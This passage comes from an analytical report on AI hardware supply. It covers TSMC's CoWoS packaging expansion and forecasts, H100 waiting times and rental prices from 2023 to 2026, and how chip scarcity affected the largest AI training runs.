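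World Journal reported that TSMC also began outsourcing more of the CoWoS process to packaging contractors in 2026, while concentrating on the most advanced steps itself. The contractors had been reluctant to expand in 2023, but three years of unmet demand had made the investment look safer.

### What the expansion cost

TSMC decided to double CoWoS capacity while cutting back elsewhere. On a July 2023 call, it told investors that it expected revenue to fall by around 10 percent that year and capital spending to be near the bottom of its planned range of $32 billion to $36 billion. Processors for AI servers accounted for only about 6 percent of its revenue. Liu warned on the same call that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over AI into the long term, and that TSMC could not predict whether the sudden demand would last through 2024.

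By July 2026 TSMC was much more confident. It raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It planned to spend 10 to 20 percent of the total, or between $6 billion and $12.8 billion, on advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and some smaller items, and 70 to 80 percent on advanced logic production.

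TSMC does not disclose what it pays for CoWoS machines, but its budget allows a rough estimate. If capacity rises by 60,000 wafers per month in 2026 and the budget's whole packaging category goes to CoWoS, each additional wafer per month costs between $100,000 and $213,000. The category covers much more than CoWoS, which inflates the estimate, but the estimate also leaves out some of the machines that started running in 2026, because TSMC paid for them from the previous year's budget.

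TSMC has to decide how far to trust its customers' forecasts before spending this money. Wei joked on the July 2026 call that every customer tells him the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If several cloud companies each plan to win the same business, their forecasts can all be sincere and still add up to too many chips. Wei said TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not sit in storage.

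### Why wafers are not chips

The newest accelerators have larger interposers than the H100, so fewer fit on a CoWoS wafer. Each one also has more computing power. The number of wafers can therefore grow faster than the number of chips but slower than total computing power.

Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Its interposer must hold both dies, each close to the reticle limit of 26 by 33 mm, and four stacks on either side. With narrow gaps, that takes about 57 by 53 mm, or 3,020 mm². A regular grid on a 300 mm wafer fits 16 of these interposers, compared with 28 for the H100.

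Nvidia rates its eight-B200 machine at 72 petaflops with eight-bit numbers, compared with 32 for the H100 machine.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies per package | 1 | 2 |
| HBM stacks per package | 5 | 8 |
| Estimated interposer area | 1,700 mm² | 3,020 mm² |
| Packages per wafer | 28 | 16 |
| Rated petaflops per package | 4 | 9 |
| Rated petaflops per wafer | 112 | 144 |

A wafer of B200s therefore has 43 percent fewer packages but 29 percent more computing power. About half of the gain comes from fitting 32 logic dies on the wafer instead of 28, and the rest from each die being about an eighth faster.

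If TSMC had used all of its CoWoS capacity for H100s at the end of 2023 and for B200s at the end of 2025, the number of wafers would have grown 4.8 times, the number of accelerators only 2.8 times, and their total computing power 6.2 times. These figures are only illustrative, because TSMC also packaged Google's TPUs, AMD's accelerators and other chips. They assume equal yields, although larger packages are harder to make.

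TSMC is still making its interposers larger. It has begun mass production of packages with 5.5 times the area of the reticle limit and says that more than 98 percent of them work, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. The interposers planned for 2028 will be 14 times the limit, or about 12,000 mm², so only three or four will fit on a round wafer. TSMC is therefore developing CoPoS, which replaces the wafer with a rectangular panel that wastes less space at the edges. World Journal reported that trial production should start in mid-2027 and that the first full production line, in Chiayi in southern Taiwan, should be ready at the end of 2028.

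Newer chips also take longer to test. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as one from the H100's generation, and that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. If TSMC and its partners do not buy enough test equipment, finished packages could pile up waiting to be tested.

### The shortage in 2026

In July 2026 Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Analysts cited by World Journal in June put the gap between supply and demand at about 20 percent and expected it to shrink to about 10 percent by the end of the year. In September the research firm Counterpoint thought the gap could stay at around 20 percent in 2026 and fall to roughly 10 percent only in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC Taps GlobalFoundries In $2B AI Chip Deal*.

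About 20 percent of orders still went unfilled, the same shortfall that Liu described in September 2023, even though TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity several times over. The comparison is inexact because customers may have exaggerated their needs by different amounts in the two years.

World Journal's more optimistic forecast depended on packaging contractors adding capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers per month, which would have brought the total to nearly 200,000. That timing now looks much too early. In November, the Taiwanese news report *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* (UDN) cited a DigiTimes forecast that the two main contractors, ASE and Amkor, would receive orders for 466,000 wafers of CoWoS-like packaging in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. That implies orders for about 85,000 wafers in 2026, or about 7,000 a month. DigiTimes expects the two companies to reach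 a combined capacity of 65,000 wafers per month only at the end of 2027.

Machines had also become harder to get. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported in July that delivery took at least seven to nine months. TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among the equipment makers, which feared delivering late. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's estimate of its company-wide equipment needs had almost doubled in six months. TSMC had reportedly stopped bargaining for discounts and was placing that year's orders at existing prices.

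Tom's Hardware also relayed a report that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by as much as 20 percent, which TSMC has not confirmed. In July 2023, an analyst had suggested a price rise, noting that packaging earned TSMC less than its average margin, and Wei answered that customers most wanted an assured supply.

### GlobalFoundries and Intel

On 8 October 2026, the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries announced that it would make silicon interposers for TSMC at its factory in Malta, New York. The five-year contract is worth $2 billion, according to CNA's *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC*. It will not ease the current shortage, because GlobalFoundries does not expect to start increasing production until the first half of 2028.

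The agreement also covers only one part of the process. TSMC or another company will still have to attach the chips and memory, mount the result on a substrate and test it, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*. The interposers are for CoWoS-S, the version the H100 used. DigiTimes expects the newer CoWoS-L to account for 54.6 percent of high-end AI accelerators shipped for cloud data centres by 2027.

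For now, TSMC has to fly advanced wafers from its Arizona factory to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor's American packaging site is expected to open in 2028 and TSMC's own in 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*.

Intel offers a more complete alternative. Its EMIB process replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges. Intel embeds these in the package substrate only where chips need dense connections, as Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps* explains. This uses much less silicon. In EMIB-T, the newest version, vertical connections through the bridges give power a shorter route to the chips.

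On 4 December 2026, Intel said that the first customer had completed a design for its EMIB-T packaging technology and that production would increase in 2027, according to World Journal's *英特爾先進封裝報捷 完成首家客戶的設計定案 助明年擴產*. Hardwareluxx's *Intel Foundry konkretisiert EMIB-T* cautions that a completed design is not yet series production. Intel plans to spend $2.7 billion in 2027 and 2028 on machines and automation for a new packaging factory in Penang, Malaysia. It broke ground there in late 2021, and the first stage was ready about five years later.

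TSMC and Intel disagree about who is ahead in making large packages. In October Wei said that TSMC was producing packages at five times the reticle limit and that he did not believe anyone else could, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. In December Intel said it had started making the first packages at nine times the limit and was the only company to do so, according to UDN's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位*. Both could be right about their own production if Intel has made only a small first batch.

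DigiTimes expects Amazon to begin using an earlier version of EMIB for some of its Trainium 3 accelerators in the first half of 2027, and Google to adopt EMIB-T for a TPU in the first half of 2028. TecnoAndroid reported that Taiwanese analysts expect EMIB-T capacity to equal 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers per month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. DigiTimes still expects TSMC to package 85.8 percent of high-end cloud accelerators in 2027.

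Wei has welcomed the competition. Accelerators that Intel packages may still need logic dies from TSMC, and logic wafers are a larger part of TSMC's business than packaging. He also hinted in October that TSMC would help customers if Intel could not deliver enough packages, which could return some of the demand to TSMC.

### Targets for 2027 and 2028

TSMC has not published a capacity target for 2027 or 2028, so the estimates come from brokers, equipment makers and the press. UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* reports that in June 2026 a Taiwanese brokerage raised its forecast for the end of 2027 from 170,000 wafers per month to 180,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) relays a September report in the Taiwanese press that TSMC plans to double its capacity to 260,000 by 2028.

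| Origin of the estimate | 2027 | 2028 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokerage, June | 180,000 | 220,000 | UDN |
| Supply chain, July | at least 200,000 | – | Chen |
| Market optimists, July | 240,000–260,000 | – | Eastmoney |
| Taiwanese press, September | – | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |
| Industry estimates, October | 227,000 | – | Tom's Hardware |

In the highest forecast, TSMC reaches 260,000 one year earlier than in the September news story. The brokerage expects TSMC to have less capacity at the end of 2028 than Tom's Hardware reports as the target for 2027. Tom's Hardware's figures would also require capacity to more than double from 106,000 in one year. TrendForce itself expected an increase of more than 60 percent in 2027, according to World Journal. From 130,000, that would be more than 208,000, close to the supply-chain figure.

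TSMC said at its 2026 technology forum that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year between 2022 and 2027, World Journal reported. If capacity in 2022 was about the 8,000 wafers per month that DigiTimes reported for mid-2023, it would have to grow by 86 percent a year to reach 180,000 in 2027, and by about 100 percent a year to reach 260,000. TSMC would more naturally have described the faster rate as doubling every year, so its statement favours the lower targets, though only weakly because the starting figure is uncertain.

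Whether the shortage continues through 2027 depends on which capacity estimate is right. DigiTimes expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers that year, or about 180,000 a month. If monthly capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 180,000 wafers during the year, it will average 155,000, which is 14 percent less than demand. If it rises to 200,000, the shortfall will be about 9 percent, close to Counterpoint's forecast. If it rises to 227,000, supply will almost match demand, and if it rises to 260,000, TSMC will have about 8 percent more capacity than it needs.

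Wei told analysts in July 2026 that he expected demand for TSMC's chips to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, though he was not sure whether it would dip before then.

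## Waiting times and rental prices after 2023

For most buyers, the H100 shortage ended in the spring of 2024, about a year after it began. H100 rental prices kept falling until October 2025, then rose again as a new shortage developed.

### Shorter waits and surplus chips

UBS estimated that the wait for an H100 fell from 8 to 11 months in late 2023 to three or four months by February 2024. *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop* (Klotz, 2024) cites an April DigiTimes report in which Terence Liao, general manager of Dell Taiwan, put the wait lower, at 8 to 12 weeks. Packaging and the steps after it take about eight weeks, so Dell's customers were waiting little longer than the last stages of production take. Liao spoke for only one server seller, but other server makers also told DigiTimes that supply was easing.

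Klotz thought that only developers of large language models, such as OpenAI, were still short of chips, because each wanted tens or hundreds of thousands.

TrendForce reported in February 2024 that some companies with more H100s than they needed were reselling them, because unused machines were expensive to maintain and H100s were no longer so hard to find. Renting had also become easier. Amazon, for example, had introduced a service that let customers book GPUs for short periods. Companies that had hoarded chips in 2023, fearing they would find none later, had less reason to keep them, and each chip they sold was one fewer that Nvidia had to supply. Neither TrendForce nor Klotz gave the number of chips resold, so it is hard to say how much resales shortened the queue.

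### Why packaging stayed short

TSMC was still short of packaging capacity in 2026, more than two years after the wait for H100s had collapsed. Both can be true because the wait depends on the queue for one product:

wait ≈ unfilled orders ÷ shipments per month

TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 8,000 wafers per month in mid-2023 to about 14,500 at the end of the year. If the H100's share of that capacity and the number of unfilled orders had stayed the same, a wait of 8 to 11 months would have fallen to 4.4 to 6.1 months. For the wait to fall to three or four months, the number of unfilled orders also had to fall by about a third.

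Cancelled duplicate orders probably account for some of the shorter waiting times, since a start-up that had asked two cloud companies for the same chips would cancel one request once the other was filled. Nobody seems to have published a count of cancellations, so their effect has to be inferred.

The American ban on sales to China removed other orders. Tom's Hardware suggested that the ban might have left Nvidia with spare H100 silicon, but doubted that this could explain such a large fall in waiting times. That doubt is reasonable, because the Chinese orders at risk were worth a little over $5 billion, about one month of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the autumn 2023 rate, and Nvidia had planned to deliver them over the whole of 2024.

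Over a longer period, packaging stayed scarce mainly because customers moved on to newer chips. Blackwell accelerators need many of the same packaging machines as the H100 and take up more of each wafer, so TSMC's lines could stay full while orders for H100s dwindled.

UBS had thought the shorter waits meant that Nvidia's growth might soon peak, because once Nvidia had worked through its backlog, it would have only new orders to fill and its revenue would probably fall. But Nvidia's data-centre revenue was more than seven times as high in the quarter that ended in October 2026 as in the same quarter of 2023, as one would expect if customers had replaced their H100 orders with orders for newer chips.

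Renters in 2025 could also use chips that TSMC had packaged years earlier, such as H100s built in 2023. The price of renting an H100 for a year reached its lowest point in October 2025, while TSMC's packaging capacity was still very tight.

### How the forecasts turned out

In July 2023, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that the H100 would be sold out until the first quarter of 2024 and that GPU shortages would last through the second. These forecasts were a good guide for H100 buyers. The wait fell sharply during the first quarter, although a customer who ordered in February could still expect delivery only in May or June. In the second quarter, the wait fell close to the time needed for production. Packaging stayed scarce for more than two years after the forecast dates, but Patel and colleagues had not offered those dates as a prediction of when that scarcity would end.

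Mark Liu forecast that the packaging shortage would ease by about March 2025, but it continued through 2026. TSMC expanded even faster than it had promised, but he had underestimated demand. The H100 shortage, however, eased almost a year before his date.

SemiAnalysis would therefore have been a good guide for a start-up deciding in 2023 when to buy H100s, but a chip designer that relied on Liu would have been too optimistic about getting TSMC to package a new accelerator in 2025.

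### The price of an hour on an H100

Cloud companies quote rent in dollars per GPU per hour. The longest public record comes from SemiAnalysis, which has tracked rental contracts since 2023. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the firm surveys more than 100 cloud companies and other buyers and sellers of computing time each month. It publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which leaves out the cheapest and most expensive quarters of the market. It then checks the range against completed deals, including a few it arranged itself. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the index because it sells its more detailed price data, but few outsiders see these private contracts.

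The table also gives two other prices from the data published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The midpoints are calculated from the ranges for one-year contracts.

| Period | One-year contract | Midpoint | On-demand | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 | – | $6.62 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 | – | $5.78 |
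| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 | $3.90 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 | $2.50–3.00 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | sold out | – |

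One-year rents did not rise during the worst months of the shortage. They fell slightly between the first and second halves of 2023, which fits many accounts of cloud companies rationing chips through waiting lists. The steepest quarterly fall, 16 percent, came in the second quarter of 2024, as Dell reported shorter waits. By October 2025 the midpoint rent was 44 percent below its level in early 2023. Cloud companies had plenty of GPUs by then and were competing to rent them out before newer chips made them less valuable.

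### Why the prices must not be mixed

Customers negotiate contract prices privately. They commit to a fixed period in return for an assured supply of chips, and SemiAnalysis' figures assume that they pay 25 percent in advance.

On-demand customers can start and stop renting when they like. The provider sets a list price and often leaves it unchanged for months, lowering it if too many machines are idle and raising it if they are all in use. When demand rises, the machines therefore usually fill up before the price changes.

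Spot capacity is cheaper than on-demand capacity because the provider can take it back at any time. In November 2026, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that it typically cost 46 percent less for a group of GPUs that includes the H100. S&P Global Energy assessed on-demand and interruptible services separately when it began publishing daily GPU rental prices in December 2026.

SemiAnalysis' composite is an hourly average of prices from cloud companies and marketplaces that gives the largest clouds more weight. For the H100, it also includes the contract survey.

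Switching between these measures can produce a large false trend. The composite was $6.62 in the second half of 2023, and the one-year contract was $1.70 in October 2025. Comparing the two gives a fall of 74 percent, but over that period the contract price fell by 43 percent and the composite by 57 percent.

The measures can also move in different directions. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year contract price rose by 38 percent while the composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80, so the composite alone did not show the start of the new shortage. In April 2026, the data company Silicon Data found that long contracts, which are usually discounted, were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some customers paid extra to secure future supply (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

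### The rental shortage of 2026

SemiAnalysis saw demand for H100s hold firm and then strengthen, though until late 2025 most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply, became common. More companies were running freely downloadable models on rented chips. Image and video generators were becoming popular, and so were AI agents, which use far more computing time than chatbots because they work through many steps on their own. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter.

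The memory shortage made matters worse. Server makers raised the price of AI servers by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new installations. Customers took most of the remaining capacity in January and February. By March it was almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time.

When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, a small order by industry standards, half the providers it asked had sold out. Some customers divided up their clusters and sublet them. AI developers renewed their existing H100 contracts, some until 2028, so those chips did not return to the market. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September.

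In *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) reported that in July 2026 they knew of only a few smaller cloud companies that still offered one-year rentals, and that some of these wanted the whole contract paid in advance. A customer who pays in advance is in effect lending the cloud company the money to buy the chips, so the hourly rent understates the real cost.

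Short contracts were scarce partly because lenders preferred to finance data centres with a five-year commitment from a large, creditworthy customer. Nishball and colleagues argued that the main limit on growth had been data-centre space in 2025 and chip production in early 2026, and that financing was now becoming one of the largest obstacles. Nvidia had begun to guarantee some cloud companies a minimum income for about six years, so that they could borrow and still rent to smaller customers for short periods. In exchange, it took a share of any revenue above the minimum.

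### The latest H100 prices

The most recent one-year range in SemiAnalysis' public table is $2.10 to $2.70, for April 2026. Its midpoint is 41 percent above the October 2025 low but still about a fifth below the late 2023 level. Other indexes cover later months, but none can simply be joined to this series.

*AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news article, reports that Ornn, a trading platform for computing time, put the rental price of an H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Prices had ranged from about $2.50 to more than $3 within 30 days. In mid-October an index of completed rentals was $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sarı's median list prices for early November were $3.92 on demand and $3.26 for reserved capacity.

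That month the data-centre company IREN told investors that it had signed new contracts for H100s at double the original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. IREN did not say what the original price was. Some H100s may well have been renting for more than in 2023 by then, but the public figures cannot show whether the typical one-year contract also cost more.

### Why an old chip became dearer

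H100 rental prices rose 35 percent between January and October 2026, according to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's analysis of Ornn data, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The H100 had been on sale for more than three years when the increase began. Chips that old normally lose value because newer ones do more work for the same money. The six-year-old A100 also became more expensive to rent.

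Rental prices rose even though the supply of accelerators was growing quickly. TSMC's packaging capacity had almost doubled during 2025, and most of the older chips were still running. Demand must therefore have grown faster than supply.

정 reported that companies were turning to the H100 because they could not get enough Blackwell chips or chips from the next generation, Rubin. Ornn's prices fit this explanation. In September a B200, which is a Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75 an hour, about twice as much as an H100, but Nvidia rates it at 9 petaflops with eight-bit numbers, compared with 4 for the H100. An hour's rental therefore cost about 82 cents per petaflop on the H100 and 75 cents on the B200, so a company that could get either chip would usually have chosen the B200.

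The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that large technology companies were exaggerating their profits by overestimating how long AI chips would stay useful. So far, rental prices in 2026 are evidence against his argument, but they reflect a shortage and would be a poor guide to the value of a six-year-old chip if new ones were plentiful.

### Signs of relief for newer chips

Rents for the newest chips began to fall in November 2026. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300, later versions of Blackwell, had dropped 10 percent in a month, the first monthly fall for many of these contracts (IBTimes UK, *'Actually Online Right Now'*). SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply (华尔街见闻, *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？*, 2026, in Chinese). Nvidia and its partners were preparing more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and Elon Musk's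 SpaceX was building 3 gigawatts.

American export rules also helped, as they had after the 2023 ban. Because of the rules, about 300 megawatts of capacity that had been rented to foreign customers needed new tenants. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported that data centres in Asia that had planned to serve Chinese companies were trying to rent their machines to Americans.

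Musk replied that rents were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed mattered little, and that large, well-connected clusters were becoming much more expensive. He had an interest on both sides of the market, since SpaceX rented out GPUs and was also looking for GB300s to run its chatbot, Grok. One of SpaceX's offers fits his claim poorly. According to Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, the company was seeking a tenant for about 50,000 H200s from early 2027 at around $5 an hour, when Ornn's price was $6.53. SpaceX may have been offering a bulk discount, or it may have expected rents to fall.

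The H100's rental price rose again in the week to 28 November, while the B300's fell by 5.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

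## What happened to the largest training runs

The largest AI training runs kept growing after the shortage began, but slowly at first. The largest known run of 2023, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, used about two and a half times as many FLOP as GPT-4's, and no known run published in 2024 was bigger. In February 2025, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3 after a run about 17 times the size of GPT-4's. The H100s Nvidia planned to sell in 2023 would have been enough for a run that large. The total supply of chips therefore did not cap frontier training, though scarcity may have delayed the next big step by some months.

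### The largest known runs

Most developers do not publish how many FLOP they use in training, so outsiders rely on estimates. The table shows the largest runs since GPT-4 on a list kept by Epoch AI. The chip numbers come from other Epoch AI work.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | about 25,000 A100s |
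| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | TPUs, number unknown |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | unknown |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 16,000 H100s |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 17 | over 100,000 H100s |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10 | unknown |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | Meta | April 2025 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 | unknown |
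| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 24 | H100s, number unknown |

According to Epoch AI, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for about 102 days, and cost about $490 million.

Some of these estimates are much more reliable than others. Meta published the size of Llama 3.1 and the amount of text it was trained on, which is enough to calculate the FLOP directly. The Grok figures rest on public statements from xAI, which are often vague. For models such as GPT-4o, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

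The estimates also change. An older Epoch AI list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the current figure, and Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "Confident" may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Gemini Ultra's lead over GPT-4 is within that margin, but Grok 3's run would still have been almost twice as large as GPT-4's if the true figure for GPT-4 were three times the estimate and the one for Grok 3 a third of it.

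Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of four to six times. The compute used in the largest run to date grew about 4.5 times a year between GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4, and 4.3 times a year between GPT-4 and Grok 3. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 3 was almost as fast as before the shortage, but nearly all of it came at the end of that period.

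### How many H100s a larger run needed

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with sixteen-bit numbers. (Nvidia's advertised figure of 4 × 10¹⁵ is for eight-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip many zeros.) Utilisation is the proportion of this speed that the chip sustains in a real run. At 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, one H100 performs:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

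The last number is the seconds in a day. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times the size of GPT-4's, therefore needs about 32,000 chips:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, which works out at a utilisation of 38 percent, close to the 40 percent figure. The LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov uses nearly the same rule, 10²¹ FLOP per H100 per month.

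The next table shows how many chips are needed to complete runs of various sizes in 90 days, compared with the 550,000 H100s that the Financial Times' sources expected Nvidia to ship in 2023.

| Size of run | H100s needed | Share of 550,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵) | 6,800 | 1% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10²⁵) | 16,000 | 3% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 6% |
| Grok 3 (3.5 × 10²⁶) | 113,000 | 20% |
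| Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶) | 161,000 | 29% |

At only 30 percent utilisation, the 10²⁶ run would need 43,000 chips, or 8 percent of the total. Delivery timing matters more, because Nvidia shipped the chips throughout the year and a developer starting in the summer could use only those that had already arrived. But 32,000 chips is still only about a fifth of the H100s sold between May and July, roughly estimated at 150,000.

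Some companies had enough chips for much larger training runs than they carried out. Omdia estimated that Meta bought up to 150,000 H100s in 2023, and Meta used about a tenth as many to train Llama 3.1. If the true number was half Omdia's estimate, Meta still used only about a fifth of them. Inflection expected to have 22,000 H100s running by December 2023, enough to train a model with more than three times GPT-4's compute in 90 days. Its largest known model, Inflection-2, came out in November 2023 and used about half as much compute as GPT-4. Inflection had to start that run before all its chips were working, but its next model, released in March 2024, was slightly smaller.

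AI developers spread their computing power across many models that each took about as much computation to train as GPT-4. Epoch AI lists 12 models from 2024 that each took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Together they took about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is almost as much as Grok 3 and nearly 14 times as much as GPT-4. With the same chips, a single developer could have put all that computation into one model.

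### Evidence that scarcity caused a delay

A training run needs all its chips at once and closely linked, so H100s can be plentiful worldwide while no company has a cluster big enough for the next increase in scale.

Patel and Nishball described roughly this situation in *100,000 H100 Clusters* (June 2024). They agreed with people who felt that AI had stagnated since GPT-4, but thought this was only because "no one has been able to massively increase" the computing power behind a single model. A year earlier, Dylan Patel had argued that hardware would not hold the largest models back.

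According to Epoch AI's figures, the largest known training run at the end of 2024 was still Gemini Ultra's, which used 2.4 times as many FLOP as GPT-4's. If the record had grown fivefold each year from GPT-4 onwards, it would have reached 18 times GPT-4's FLOP by then.

Very large clusters also took a long time to appear. The H100 began shipping in autumn 2022, but the first data centres with close to 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, opened almost two years later. Epoch AI dates Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, to August 2024. xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, reached 100,000 in early September.

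xAI's Colossus cluster is the best evidence that chip supply mattered. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that xAI built it in 122 days, so work must have begun in about the spring of 2024. By then some buyers were waiting only two or three months for H100s. In late 2023 the wait had been 8 to 11 months, and it would probably have been longer for a new company asking for 100,000 chips. If a determined buyer could build such a cluster in four months, getting the chips may well have been the slowest part of a similar project in 2023.

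The length of the delay depends on the size of run considered. On the fivefold trend, the first run of 10²⁶ FLOP should have appeared in about March 2024. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that level, came out 11 months later. But Grok 3's run was much larger than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the trend would have reached its size only in December 2024, which makes it two months late. If training runs normally grow fourfold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, Grok 3 was about a month early.

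The record for training compute also grew slowly for a long stretch before the shortage. In September 2021 Google published FLAN, a model that Epoch AI estimates took 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Over the next 18 months the record rose by only about a third, and then GPT-4 raised it almost eightfold. There was no comparable rush for chips in those months, so a flat stretch in the record is weak evidence of a shortage. The jump to GPT-4 was also unusually big, which makes the growth that followed look slow.

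### Data-centre construction

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs a building, cooling and as much electricity as a small city. Epoch AI estimates that a developer typically needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, but one to two years to build a data centre for hundreds of thousands.

Hardly anyone had a reason to plan such a site before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A company that decided to build one the next day would normally have finished between late 2023 and late 2024, even with unlimited H100s. The sites in Papillion and Memphis opened within that period. Companies can also wait for chips while they build, so an 8-to-11-month queue would have delayed only projects whose buildings were ready before the chips arrived.

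*100,000 H100 Clusters* is largely about the problems of running so many chips together, such as power, networking and hardware failures. In *Multi-Datacenter Training* (September 2024), Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros named construction, permits, regulation and power as the physical limits on larger clusters. They wrote that developers were already preparing clusters of more than 300,000 GPUs for 2025.

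OpenAI joined several clusters to train GPT-4.5. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the computing power it needed "was not available as part of one cluster" (quoted by Lockwood in *GPT 4.5*). OpenAI therefore had enough chips for a run ten times the size of GPT-4's before it had them in one place. Google probably trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres too. This method needs fast connections between sites and new software, so it takes time to prepare.

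Developers could also have trained for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. With 10,000 H100s, however, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 289 days, about three times as long as GPT-4's, and competitors would release several models in the meantime.

xAI's 122 days are the main objection to blaming construction. Epoch AI treats that speed as exceptional, and a company without Musk's money and impatience might not have matched it in 2023 with any number of chips. But the record depends on the fastest builder, and one was enough to break it.

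### Users and experiments

OpenAI needed its chips both to serve ChatGPT's users and to train models. Sam Altman put users first, so the company could postpone a large training run even when it had enough chips for one.

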